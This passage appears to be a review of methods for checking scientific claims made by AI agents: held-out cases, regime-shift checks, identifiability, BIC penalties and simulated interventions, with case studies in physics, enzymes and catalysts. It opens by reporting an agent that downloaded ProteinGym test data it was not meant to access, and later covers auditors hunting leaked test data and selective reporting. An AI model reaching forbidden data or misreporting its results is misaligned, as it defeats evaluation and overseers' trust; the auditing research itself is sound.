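Queen and colleagues discovered the ProteinGym download because DiscoveryAgent saves its state after every query and keeps every version of its code. A separate audit agent, a language model that can search these records, traced a set of stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the system to the end of round 5, because deleting the file would have left behind any code or notes that depended on it. They then blocked known sources of the data, tightened file access and resumed from round 6. Later audits found no further access.

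The records made a large difference in planned tests too. Queen and colleagues falsified 25 of the 50 claims in a report and asked auditors to find them. The best auditor, running on GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 0.965 out of 1 with the records and 0.268 without them, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. In a small trial with people, four reviewers who had the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while four who had only the paper and the code averaged 0.25.

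Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with an automated auditor that looked for faults such as leaked test data and selective reporting. Its accuracy was 51% when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Many of the faults in both studies were planted, and real ones may be harder to recognise. An auditor also can't detect access to the hidden cases if the system never logged it, so the program that holds those cases should record each request itself.

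Once an agent has seen detailed results for a set of test cases, those results can influence the mechanisms it proposes, so the reviewer needs new cases to test them. With a simulation, the reviewer can write down in advance how cases will be chosen, including the range of conditions, and draw a new random set each time. Fixing this procedure prevents anyone from replacing a failed test with an easier one.

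### Two failures in a simulated physics world

He and colleagues replayed 31 archived runs by three agents on DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of invented worlds. Although the agents could see neither the held-out particle paths nor the score for their explanations, the runs still showed two kinds of failure.

In one run, an agent submitted a law that was 3.7 standard deviations away from its own observations. The agent could have caught this without held-out data by comparing the law with results it already had. In another run, the submitted law agreed with everything the agent had seen and matched every held-out path to within the noise, but it named the wrong force. The agent had experimented only under mild conditions, where the wrong force and the right one have the same effect. Holding out the test cases couldn't expose this mistake, because the held-out paths didn't distinguish the two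 forces either.

He and colleagues then gave an agent two readings after each experiment: the misfit between its current law and all the data it had collected, in units of the noise, and the range it had explored for each setting it could change. Neither reading used the held-out paths or the explanation score, so the final evaluation stayed separate from the agent's search. The agent had to acknowledge the readings in one sentence before doing anything else. When the researchers had put the same readings at the top of the prompt, the agent didn't mention them for an entire run.

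One comparison used two runs in a world with three hidden species of particle, and the agent fitted twelve successive laws in each. In the run without the readings, its misfit stayed above twenty times the noise level, which is the misfit a correct law would reach. The law it submitted still predicted the held-out paths well enough to pass, but its explanation gave the force field the wrong form and scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75.

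With the readings, the agent got stuck at the same level of misfit. In the fourth round, it noted that the misfit was far above the noise. Instead of collecting more paths like those it had, it decided to test whether the species differed in how strongly they produce and respond to the force. In later laws, it gave each species its own strength, and the misfit fell from 19.6 to about twice the noise level. The final law had three strengths in the ratio 1 : 3 : −2. Its explanation scored 1.0, and its error on the held-out paths was ninety times smaller.

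This is one pair of runs in one world, and an agent can do much better or worse when it tries again. He and his colleagues call it "an existence proof, not an evaluation". They predict that protected verdicts will reduce false discoveries and propose a controlled test, but they did not run it. The example does suggest that reviewers should ask for the misfit and the explored range, which takes little effort, before using up any hidden cases on a rule.

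### Whether hidden cases are wasted

Simulations hidden from the agent still count as evidence for any rule that passes them, so they aren't wasted, even if each takes days and the agent might have found a better rule with all of them. Suppose there is time for 20 independent simulations, each with two equally likely outcomes, and every rule the agent could return is wrong. The table uses the earlier chance-fit estimate to show how likely the agent is to return a rule that fits all 20.

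| Wrong rules the agent could return | Agent searches with all 20 cases | Agent searches with 15, and the reviewer tests its chosen rule on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 61% | 3% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 3% |

Holding back five cases greatly reduces the chance of a false success when the search is large, but doesn't change it when the search is small. Reviewers seldom know how large the search was.

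Withholding test cases can make the agent miss the right rule even when it is among the candidates. In a search of a million rules, about 30 wrong ones would also fit the 15 cases, so the agent may choose one of those and fail the test. The reviewer can then release the five withheld cases for the next search and run new ones for the next verdict.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents also did better when 20% of their labelled data was reserved for scoring and selection than when they managed their own splits, although they had much more data to spare. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which lets every case take a turn as test data instead of setting some aside, wouldn't have prevented the false 63%, because the analyst would still have chosen the attributes using the same data that scored them.

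When accurate simulations are scarce, the agent can search with a faster surrogate, and the reviewer can reserve the accurate method to test the mechanism it proposes. If there are only six cases and no surrogate, it may be reasonable to let the agent use all of them. The result is then a conjecture that fits those six cases and remains untested until someone simulates a new one.

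## Choosing new cases: the same conditions or different ones

A new simulation can repeat the conditions of the cases that suggested the mechanism, or change them. Repeating them is easier, but simulating more small swings of a pendulum would never show that the constant-period rule fails for large ones. The table compares four kinds of new case, using the one-metre pendulum as an example.

| New case | Pendulum example | What it can expose | Cost |
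|---|---|---|---|
| Same regime | 12° | A rule that fitted by luck | One run, where the reviewer has already checked the simulation |
| Adjacent regime | 30° | A rule that holds only near its suggesting cases | One run, plus a check that the simulation still works there |
| Limit with a known answer | 180° | A rule that conflicts with basic physics | Often no run at all |
| Setting where rivals disagree most | 90° | Whichever rival is wrong | A prediction from each rival, then one run |

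A pendulum on a rigid rod, released at exactly 180 degrees, balances upright and never swings back. The period must grow without limit as the release angle approaches 180 degrees, so a rule that predicts 2.0 seconds at every angle can be rejected without running a simulation. Passing at a known limit is weaker evidence for a rule than failing is against it, because many wrong rules are right in some limit, as the constant-period rule is for vanishingly small swings.

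The constant-period rule and the exact formula disagree more beyond 90 degrees. At 170 degrees, ten swings take about 49 seconds by the exact formula and 20 by the constant-period rule. But a cord goes slack if the release angle is above 90 degrees, and the pendulum equation ignores this and still returns a period. Omissions like this are more likely further from familiar conditions, so a mismatch there may come from an error in the simulation. The new setting should be far enough away for the competing predictions to differ by more than the error, but near enough for the simulation and the claim to apply.

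If a rule sorts cases into two kinds, such as stable and unstable compounds, the reviewer also has to decide which kind to test. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Klayman and Ha that looking for confirmation of a rule can also refute it, depending on how the rule relates to the truth. The reviewer seldom knows whether a rule is too broad or too narrow, so the new cases should include some that the rule accepts and some that it rejects.

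### What happens in a shifted range

Researchers who build equation-finding programs often test a formula both inside and outside the range of the original data. *Foundation models for equation discovery in high energy physics* (2025) does this with simulated angles of leptons, the family of particles that includes electrons and muons. In several independent runs using only part of the range, the symbolic regression program PySR found a complicated formula that fitted that part but differed greatly from the true distribution elsewhere. LLM-SR, in which a language model proposes the formulas, found the correct expression.

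A shifted range can also change which of two methods is more accurate. On one set of physics problems in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), LLM-SR had a slightly smaller error than ICSR in the original range (0.0016 against 0.0020, where 0 is perfect). In the shifted range, its error was about three times ICSR's (0.055 against 0.018).

Different conditions aren't always harder, though. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) describes a system whose score on 129 equations rose from 79.1 to 85.3 when the range shifted. The score probably rose because it used relative error, which makes a small miss look large when the true value is close to zero. Fewer equations had such values in the new range. A version of the score that trimmed 5% of the points fell slightly, from 96.1 to 95.4. A reviewer should therefore be able to say why a wrong rule would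 do worse under the new conditions.

A wrong formula can still give good results in both ranges. The best method in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* had errors of 0.00002 and 0.0001 in the two ranges but recovered the exact formula less than 3% of the time.

### Finding where rivals disagree

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, show how much the choice of setting can matter. A competitive inhibitor slows an enzyme by blocking the place where its raw material, the substrate, would bind. A noncompetitive inhibitor disables the enzyme whether or not the substrate has bound. In suitable units, with S for the amount of substrate and I for the amount of inhibitor, the reaction rates are

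competitive: S/(1 + I + S)

noncompetitive: S/((1 + I)(1 + S)).

Suppose I is 1. When substrate is scarce (S = 0.01), either inhibitor roughly halves the rate, and the two predictions differ by only 0.5%. When substrate is plentiful (S = 100), the competitive inhibitor has almost no effect because the substrate outcompetes it, while the noncompetitive inhibitor still halves the rate. An agent could run hundreds of experiments with scarce substrate and learn less about the mechanism than from one experiment with plentiful substrate.

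*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such settings. A small language model proposes many mechanisms, and a larger one chooses a main hypothesis, some alternatives and the regions to test. While confidence is low, the system runs the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most, then refits them all. It also refits the leading candidate to resampled data and lowers confidence in that candidate if the result changes. Once confidence is high, the system chooses experiments that improve the fit of the surviving mechanism.

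The system needed between a half and a fifth as many experiments as the strongest competing methods. It recovered the exact rate law in 35.1% of 57 simulated enzyme tasks, using mainly GPT-4o-mini, which is now a very old model. Its experiments had no noise, so the largest disagreement was always the easiest to see. With a less exact simulation, a reviewer should look for the setting x where

|p₁(x) − p₂(x)| / e(x)

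is largest. Here p₁ and p₂ are the rivals' predictions and e is the simulation's error at that setting.

This approach works only for rival explanations that someone has thought of. A test in an adjacent regime doesn't need a list of rivals, so it is more useful when a claim is new. Agents don't reliably run one unprompted. In *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can discover mechanisms, they predicted well but often relied on untested assumptions and stopped without exploring further.

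### Telling muons from electrons in ice

Eulig published the most detailed study of this problem in June 2026. In it, AI agents used Geant4, a program that simulates how particles travel through matter, to study a light detector in glacial ice. They had to find out whether photon arrival times at a single detector module can distinguish a passing muon from a passing electron.

A charged particle that moves through ice faster than light does emits Cherenkov light in a cone around its path. A muon travels in a long straight line, and only a short stretch of its track sends its cone of light toward the module, so the first photons arrive in a sharp burst. A sparse tail follows, from scattered light and light emitted by electrons that the muon has knocked loose. An electron instead produces a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds.

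A muon should therefore have a larger share of its photons close behind the first one. Eulig measured this early fraction as

f(W) = (photons arriving within W of the first) / (all photons in the event),

with W at about 1 nanosecond. It separates the particles at 10 and 20 metres from the module. At 25 metres only about four photons arrive per event, so the 50 events in one run are too few to show a difference.

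The standard deviation of arrival times, an alternative measure, is about the same for both particles at 10 metres but 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres. An agent that tested it at only one distance could easily be wrong about another.

Eulig wrote four sets of instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through each set five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each worked through each set once, for a total of 28 runs. The table shows how many runs ended with a result that looked right but a mechanism that was wrong.

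| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| An open question, with a free choice of distances from 10 to 25 metres | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The same question at three set distances, with five required steps, including a challenge to the agent's own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Both measures to compute, with a partly correct claim about the spread and a false one about early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
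| All runs | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

A run counted only if it met two conditions. First, the agent's method had to reproduce the claimed result on the agent's own data, at the distances the agent had offered as evidence. Second, the agent's explanation had to contradict those data, or the agent had to present it as general after testing only one or two regimes. One Gemini 2.5 Pro run failed the first condition. The agent claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, but its method scored 0.56 at that distance, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

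Reports that gave no mechanism could not count toward the total, so the zero for Claude Opus 4.6 under the five-step instructions is less impressive than it looks. Three of the five agents given those instructions fell back on counting photons, and a fourth used a statistical classifier. All five had computed an early fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which were too wide to show the burst. All five Claude agents that were given the formula used the measure correctly and warned that it was unreliable at 25 metres, but none of the five that started from the open question discovered the measure.

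### A window that tracked the photon count

Three of the Claude agents given the open question saw that early light mattered, but they defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range. The table compares that scaled window with a fixed 1-nanosecond window by showing the average share of an event's photons that fall inside each.

| Distance | Scaled window, electrons | Scaled window, muons | Fixed window, electrons | Fixed window, muons |
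|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The fixed-window figures at 25 metres come from a larger sample pooled from other runs, and the difference between them is within the noise. At 10 metres, which particle scores higher depends on the window. The agents attributed the electrons' higher score to a sharper burst of light from the compact shower, but in the same events the muons have the sharper burst.

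The scaled window was tracking the number of photons. At 10 metres, the median electron event had 114 photons and the median muon event had 14. If 2% of photons from either particle arrived very late, at least one late photon would appear in 90% of electron events (1 − 0.98¹¹⁴) but only 25% of muon events. A single late photon can stretch an event's time range several-fold, and the first quarter of that longer range then contains nearly all the other photons. At 25 metres, both particles produce about four photons, so each would have an 8% chance of a late one, and the difference disappears.

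All three agents found that the separation weakened with distance and limited their claims accordingly. These limits made their rule more accurate, but their explanation was still wrong at 10 metres, where the rule worked best.

### The regime-shift check

In the other four cases, the agent chose a measure based on the spread of arrival times and gave a reason that should have applied at every distance. Eulig proposes a check with four steps:

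1. Find the agent's stated reason why its measure separates the two kinds of particle.
2. Turn that reason into a signed prediction at an adjacent setting that the agent did not use when it proposed the measure.
3. Look up the result at that setting, or run one simulation if there is none.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the mechanism before anyone accepts a claim based on it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, argued from the physics of showers that electrons have the wider spread at every distance tested. Its data at 10 metres were consistent with this, with spreads of 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. The signed prediction for 20 metres is also that electrons have the wider spread, but the agent's own table lists 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons. The existing data therefore contradict the prediction, and no new simulation is needed to test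 it.

One of the Claude agents was told, falsely, that electrons have the larger early fraction. All five agents given those instructions, including this one, rejected the claim on the evidence. This agent then chose the spread as its measure and wrote that the geometry of the muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It did not test that explanation against the data, and its own figures at 10 metres were 6.73 for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

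The three agents with the scaled window had limited their claims, so the regime-shift check had no general prediction to test. For these agents, Eulig uses a companion recomputation, which applies a measure already known to be sound to the same data. With that measure, the fixed window, muons are ahead at 10 metres, which refutes the explanation. The recomputation takes one calculation and no new simulation, but it requires knowing the right measure in advance, so it suits replications and benchmarks. The regime-shift check can also test new claims.

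The regime-shift check flagged four of the seven cases, and the recomputation flagged the other three. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the runs and says that the perfect score isn't a detection rate. The seven cases used to test the checks had also suggested them. The score was also close to guaranteed, because a run counted as a case largely when its explanation conflicted with its data, and the checks look for the same conflict. The score doesn't show how often the checks would flag a sound mechanism either.

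Such false alarms are a real possibility because the comparisons are noisy. In separate runs of 50 events, the order of the two spreads reversed in 10 of 25 runs at 10 metres and 5 of 26 at 25 metres. This affected one of the four flagged cases, where Gemini 2.5 Flash called the spread a robust sign of a muon. Its own run at 25 metres gave muons the smaller spread, but when Eulig pooled all the runs, muons had the larger one, as the agent had predicted. A reviewer should therefore simulate enough events to make the random error smaller than the expected difference, keeping in mind that halving the error takes four times as many events.

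The study covers one simulator at one particle energy, and Eulig classified every run alone. With four cases in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The Gemini models ran only once on each set of instructions and in different software, so their results are hard to compare with Claude's. Newer models have since surpassed all three. Eulig claims only that the failure exists, and seven documented cases are enough to show that.

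### A design rule for copper catalysts

In March 2026, WPI-AIMR, a materials institute at Tohoku University in Japan, announced that researchers had used an AI agent to find "the universal design principle" for a family of catalysts (*AI Agent Accelerates Catalyst Discovery For Sustainable Fuel Development*). The catalysts use electricity to turn carbon dioxide into products with two or more carbon atoms, such as ethylene and ethanol. Each consists of copper with scattered single atoms of another metal, called the dopant.

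The full account is in Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Catalysis AI Agent Guides Discovering the Universal Design Principle*. The cases that suggested the mechanism were about 80 measurements from some 50 published experiments, covering 29 dopants, together with DFT calculations. The researchers expected dopants that help two carbon atoms join to give more of the desired products, but they found no significant correlation across all the dopants. The agent then suggested sorting the dopants into classes, and the researchers arrived at five groups, each with its own straight line. Five lines have ten adjustable numbers, and the choice of groups adds more freedom. According to the commentary *AI agents as co-designers of catalysts* (2026), the agent had also suggested examining other things, including competing reactions and the simulation method, so grouping was one of several options after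 the first analysis failed.

The rule's formula changed in response to the data too. It predicts how strongly carbon monoxide binds to the dopant from

φ = |10 − N − X + Y|,

where N is the dopant's column in the periodic table and X is its electronegativity, a measure of how strongly it attracts electrons. The formula explained 53% of the variation with N alone and 77% with X added. The researchers then looked at the remaining outliers and introduced Y, which is zero except for chromium, manganese, iron, palladium and platinum. That raised the figure to 94%. For palladium, the correction changes φ from 2.2 to 4.2. Metals beyond column 10 have a separate version without N.

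Wang and colleagues justify Y by saying that the five metals have half-filled or completely filled outer d electron shells. But molybdenum and technetium also have half-filled d shells, and the formula gives them no correction. The choice of metals seems to match the outliers more closely than the stated reason.

Some of the tests went beyond the cases that suggested the formula. The formula also matched calculated binding energies for rare-earth and alkaline-earth dopants, which is a real change of regime. But these energies also came from DFT, so the match doesn't show that the formula agrees with nature. Wang and colleagues also compared their calculations with measured yields for seven rare-earth dopants, but all seven were among the 29 dopants in the original data.

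Yttrium is the clearest new case. The researchers chose it using the rule, made the catalyst and found that 60% of the current went into the desired products, close to the predicted trend. But the published catalysts already averaged more than 50%, so the rival rule that almost any dopant helps would have predicted much the same. A stronger test would be to make a catalyst that should do badly according to the rule, because the two rules disagree about that case, although this means spending laboratory time on a catalyst that will probably fail. For now, the claim that the rule is universal rests on one new catalyst, whose result fits the simpler rule almost as well.

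### A strain law for spiral molecules

In *From Data to Theory*, Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026) built an agent that chooses an equation, fits it to data and judges the result. It ran on GPT-4 or GPT-5. Two of its tasks concerned the energy gap between the highest filled and lowest empty electron levels in helicenes, which are spiral molecules made of joined benzene rings.

The first task was to recall Kuhn's equation, which describes how the gap shrinks as the molecule gets longer:

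ΔE = (h²/8mL²)(N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N).

Here h is Planck's constant, m the mass of an electron, L the length of the path along the molecule, N the number of mobile electrons and V₀ a fitted constant. GPT-4 instead produced (h²/8mL²)N + V₀. On molecules with 6 to 16 rings, the wrong equation explained 97.64% of the variation and the right one 97.70%.

More molecules of those lengths wouldn't help to choose between the two equations. With their fitted constants, the equations never differ by more than about 0.003 eV in that range, while each is typically off from the data by 0.03 eV. For naphthalene, which has only two rings, they would differ by about 0.09 eV. One calculation for naphthalene could rule out at least one of them, and might rule out both, since neither fit used molecules that short.

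For the second task, the agent had to extend Kuhn's equation to molecules under strain, for which there was no accepted formula. It produced different formulas from run to run and sometimes none. In the example that Alfred and Sundararaghavan print, GPT-5 changed the length L and multiplied V₀ by 1 + γ, with

γ = 2.5ε(1 − ε/0.25),

where ε is the stretch as a fraction of the original length.

The data came from *Computational study of optical absorption spectra of helicenes* (Sundararaghavan, Varshney and Simone, 2023), which used DFT to calculate the gap of one nine-ring molecule at strains from 40% compression to 100% stretch. The gap was largest at 25% stretch. Alfred and Sundararaghavan compared the law only with these data, so it wasn't tested on new data. GPT-5 usually wrote its formula before loading the data, yet some versions already placed a peak at 25%, a number that presumably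 came from the instructions or from training.

Some arithmetic would have revealed a problem. The printed γ is largest at a stretch of 12.5% and returns to zero at 25%, where the gap should peak. At 100% stretch, γ is −7.5 and the predicted gap is about −10 eV, but a gap can't be negative. Either the law is badly wrong or the printed formula differs from the one the agent plotted, which is a good reason to take the rule from the code. The law does reduce to Kuhn's equation at zero strain, as it should, but only because the agent started from that equation.

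Alfred and Sundararaghavan list the law under "pure fabrication" in *From Data to Theory*, and the evidence supports that description. The paper's abstract, however, presents the law as an example of how an agent can suggest new predictive relationships.

The law could have been tested on a case outside the original data without any new simulation. Sundararaghavan and colleagues had already plotted earlier results by Guo and colleagues for a twelve-ring molecule, whose gap peaks at a stretch of 23.5%. A mismatch could have come from the method, though, because Guo and colleagues first stretched all the atoms in proportion, which may have biased the final shape. Repeating the original calculation for twelve rings would remove that doubt.

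## Testing the claimed cause separately from the prediction

A planet on a perfectly circular orbit would move in the same way if a spring held it instead of gravity. Gravity accelerates the planet towards the centre by Γ/r², where r is its distance from the centre and Γ is the strength of the pull. A spring with the right stiffness for an orbit of radius R accelerates it by Γr/R³. The two accelerations are equal when r = R, which is always true on that orbit. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, use this example to show that a law can fit every observation of a system, including future ones, and still name the wrong force.

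A model can accurately predict orbits of many different shapes without having learned the force that produces them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. The forces it produced didn't follow Newton's law, and the law that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Testing the force directly revealed this failure, which testing the model on more orbits would not have done.

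A correct law can also predict badly if one of its numbers is slightly wrong. Suppose an agent correctly reports that gravity falls with the square of distance, but its estimate of Γ is 1% too high. If the real planet's orbit is circular, a simulated planet that starts with the same position and velocity will gain about 2% of a lap on it each lap. After five laps, the simulated planet will be about 36 degrees ahead, and its position will be wrong by more than half the orbit's radius.

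### The four outcomes

Prediction and mechanism should therefore be scored separately, as they are in Synthetic Universes, Chauhan's benchmark of familiar laws paired with altered versions. To pass on prediction, the agent's law must predict the rest of a trajectory the agent has partly seen and a new trajectory with different starting conditions. Each error, divided by a scale fixed in advance, must be no more than 0.10. To test mechanism recovery, a program compares the reported law with the hidden one over a fixed range of conditions, and the two must have the same form. In the altered gravity world, for example, force is inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.3, so the agent's exponent must be close to 2.3.

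The table gives Chauhan's names for the four outcomes and the number of altered-world trials that ended in each.

| | Mechanism recovered | Mechanism missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictive pass** | Verified recovery: 2 | Predictive alternative: 6 |
| **Predictive fail** | Unstable recovery: 3 | Failed discovery: 7 |

In two more trials, the program could not read the agent's answer. Across the 20 altered-world trials, the agent passed the prediction test in 8 and recovered the law in 5, but did both in only 2.

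The altered twins prevent an agent from passing by reciting a textbook law. *CausaLab* (2026), a test of causal discovery, also prevents this by generating a new hidden causal model for every session.

| World | Familiar law | Altered law | Predictive pass | Mechanism recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | pull ∝ x | pull ∝ x^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | pull ∝ 1/r² | pull ∝ 1/r^2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
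| Drag | drag ∝ v | drag ∝ v^1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | pull ∝ sin θ | pull ∝ sin θ (1 + 0.4\|θ\|) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Conservation and Coupling | – | – | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last row is weak evidence because the Conservation tasks were flawed and Chauhan has not finished auditing the Coupling tasks. Chauhan had also attempted only 23 of the 60 planned trials, all with one agent based on Claude Code, and one trial crashed. The two trials that used familiar laws succeeded on both counts, but two are too few to show whether familiar physics misled the agent in the altered worlds or whether those worlds were just harder.

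### Why drag and gravity gave opposite results

In one of the drag trials, the agent fitted the exponent and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It still reported the familiar linear law, reasoning that it was simpler. The linear law's errors were 0.0228 on the rest of the trajectory and 0.0840 on the new one, so it passed.

A wrong drag law can still predict speed fairly well, because drag brings objects towards rest whichever law is right. Suppose an object starts at speed 1 and slows at a rate of v^1.6, where v is its speed. If a linear law is tuned to give the correct speed at time 1, its predicted speed is never off by more than 9% of the starting speed, however long the simulation runs. The difference between the laws is much easier to see in the force. Doubling the speed doubles the drag under the linear law but roughly triples it under the v^1.6 law, so measuring the initial deceleration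 at two speeds would have distinguished them.

Predictions of orbits are much more sensitive to small errors, because timing errors accumulate from lap to lap. Chauhan suggests that this is why the agent recovered the law but failed on prediction in three of the gravity trials, though nobody has tested the explanation. In one trial, the agent used the shape of the orbit to reject an exponent of 2 and estimate 2.30. It looked at the point where the planet comes closest to the centre, which stays in the same place if the exponent is 2, as in Newton's law. With an exponent of 2.3, that point moves round by about 70 degrees between one close approach and the next if the orbit is nearly circular.

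Chauhan proposes two ways to tell a wrong law from a correct law with inaccurate numbers. One is to keep the law's form, refit only its strengths to the data the agent saw, and rerun the prediction. The other is to compare the accelerations that the reported and true laws give at the same positions, so that errors don't accumulate. In either case, a large improvement suggests the form was right. The original prediction should still count as a failure, because the agent submitted those numbers.

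### Whether the data could have separated the rivals

An agent that misses the mechanism may not have made a mistake, because its data may be equally compatible with another one. Identifiability is the question of whether the data could have separated the rivals at all. Gallo and colleagues measure it with

D = the average of (a₁ − a₂)² over the states the system visited,

where a₁ and a₂ are the accelerations (or other rates of change) that the two laws predict. If D is zero, as it is for gravity and the spring on a circular orbit, no amount of data of that kind can help. If D is small, the number of independent observations needed is proportional to σ²/D, where σ is the typical error in the measured accelerations. When an orbit's radius varies by 1%, the two forces differ by at most about 3%. It would take roughly 100 times as many observations to separate them on that orbit as on one whose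 radius varies by 10%.

Gallo and colleagues tested this on a simple three-equation model of the atmosphere. Changing one number in the equations, without changing their form, makes the model settle into a fixed state, repeat a small or large cycle, or behave chaotically. They ran two equation-finding programs, SINDy and PySR, on the resulting data and scored the equations the programs found from 0 to 1 for having the right terms and coefficients.

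With data from the fixed state, neither SINDy nor PySR scored above 0.25, whether it had 20 observations or 10,000. With the large cycle or chaos, both scored at least 0.99 once they had about 2,100 observations. With the small cycle, scores levelled off at about 0.64 for SINDy and 0.89 for PySR, but both rose to 1.0 when the researchers supplied only the terms that belonged in the equations. This did not help at the fixed state, where different combinations of the true terms fitted equally well.

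The researchers also removed every true term from SINDy's list of candidate terms. SINDy still predicted the held-out data almost perfectly for two of the five small-cycle trajectories, using an equation in which every term was wrong. The held-out data came from later in each trajectory, so they covered the same small cycle.

A reviewer should check whether the system visited states where the rival explanations predict different outcomes, not whether its behaviour was complicated. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) argues that discovery requires chaos, which may be true when the law could take almost any form. But the large cycle was regular, and both programs recovered its equations from a limited set of candidate terms.

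Poor data coverage often makes a law look simpler than it is. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), the data came from a range where x was small, which hid a nonlinear term. Several methods returned nearly linear equations, most with negligible error. Similarly, for one of Chauhan's altered pendulums, the agent reported a pull exactly proportional to the angle, with errors of only 0.0016 and 0.0068. The law failed the mechanism check, which covered a wider range of angles.

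Before blaming the agent, a reviewer can fit both rival laws to the data it had. Chauhan planned a similar check for every trial, giving a fitting program the correct family of laws. If the program still could not find a law that predicted well, the data were inadequate. These runs were unfinished, so it is unclear how many of the missed laws the agent could have recovered. In the drag trial, though, the agent's estimate of 1.54 suggests that the data contained information about the exponent.

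### Charging for an extra parameter

A drag law with a free exponent always fits at least as well as the linear law, because the exponent can be set to 1. A better fit is therefore not enough to justify the extra parameter. Chauhan uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each one:

BIC = N ln E + k ln N.

Here N is the number of observations, E is the average squared error, and k is the number of fitted parameters. The law with the lower BIC is preferred. Suppose there are 50 independent observations and the one-parameter linear law has an average squared error of 0.00040. The table shows how small the error of the two-parameter free-exponent law has to be for that law to be preferred.

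| Error with a free exponent | Gain from better fit | Penalty for the exponent | Margin for the free exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00038 | 2.6 | 3.9 | −1.3 |
| 0.00036 | 5.3 | 3.9 | +1.4 |
| 0.00020 | 34.7 | 3.9 | +30.7 |

The extra parameter is worth adding here only if it reduces the average squared error by more than about 7.5%. A margin M corresponds to odds of roughly e^(M/2), so a margin of 1.4 gives odds of only about 2 to 1 for the free exponent. Someone who had good reason beforehand to think the linear law 100 times more likely would need a margin above 9.2 to change their mind. Preferring the simpler law is therefore reasonable in the second row but not in the third.

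The calculation goes wrong if the observations aren't independent. Recording the same motion ten times as often would raise N from 50 to 500 without adding much information, but the margin in the second row would rise from 1.4 to 46.5. Gallo and colleagues correct for this by dividing N by the number of samples over which the observations remain correlated. BIC also can't distinguish between laws that fit the data equally well with the same number of parameters, such as gravity and the spring on a circular orbit, where each has one parameter and the margin is zero.

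### Changing the cause inside the simulation

When the existing data can't separate two causes, a reviewer can change one of them in the simulation. Researchers write do(X = x) for setting a variable X to the value x, regardless of what would normally determine it. This differs from finding cases in which X happened to equal x, because something else may have produced both that value and the outcome. Changing one variable by itself is often impossible in a physical experiment. For example, nobody can remove the electric charges from a real molecule and leave everything else alone, but in a simulation this takes a small edit to the input file.

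The table shows three such tests for two example claims. The first claim is that a muon's late photons are delayed by scattering in the ice. The rival explanation is that they come from electrons that the muon knocked loose. The second claim is that a drug binds to a protein because their opposite charges attract. The rival explanation is the weak van der Waals attraction between all atoms.

| Test | Muon in ice | Drug and protein |
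|---|---|---|
| Switch the cause off | Turn off scattering and count the late photons | Set the drug's charges to zero and measure the binding |
| Vary it alone | Double the average distance between scatterings, keeping absorption the same | Reduce the charges in steps, keeping the drug's shape the same |
| Swap in the rival | Compare a run that has only scattering with one that has only the loose electrons | Compare a run that has only the charges with one that has only van der Waals attraction |

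Varying one cause alone could also have helped in Eulig's study, where three agents attributed a difference between particles to a burst of light, although the difference came from the number of photons. A reviewer could randomly discard photons from the brighter events until the events for both particles had the same number. If the difference then disappeared, the burst could not be the explanation.

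Each pair of runs should use the same random seeds where possible, so that chance differences don't hide the effect. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) proposes switching off a simulator's modules one at a time, with fixed seeds, as a standard check on simulations of interacting language models. Its example is a simulated social network in which negative posts spread faster than positive ones. If the simulator includes a module that amplifies sentiment, a researcher should switch that module off before saying the pattern emerged from the interactions.

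An important cause can look irrelevant when its effects largely offset each other. Suppose the drug's charges strengthen its attraction to the protein by 8 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), but also strengthen its attraction to the surrounding water by 7. The drug has to leave the water to bind, so setting its charges to zero weakens the binding by only 1 kcal/mol. Turning off only the electrical attraction between drug and protein, while keeping the attraction to water, would weaken the binding by the full 8. A similar problem arises when either of two causes can produce the effect alone, because removing just one changes nothing.

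Gogleva and colleagues found that agents could repair simulated gene networks without being able to identify the fault. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence for the agent's explanation unless rival explanations predict that the same repair would fail.

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) built this comparison into an agent. The agent keeps several causal models, each with a diagram of what influences what and equations for the influences. It records each model's predictions, then runs the intervention for which they differ most. It keeps a revised model only if that model also accounts for the earlier results. On DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of invented worlds, the agent raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate from 7% to 56%, with about a quarter fewer experiments. The test compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better interventions.

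### Removing a term and refitting the rest

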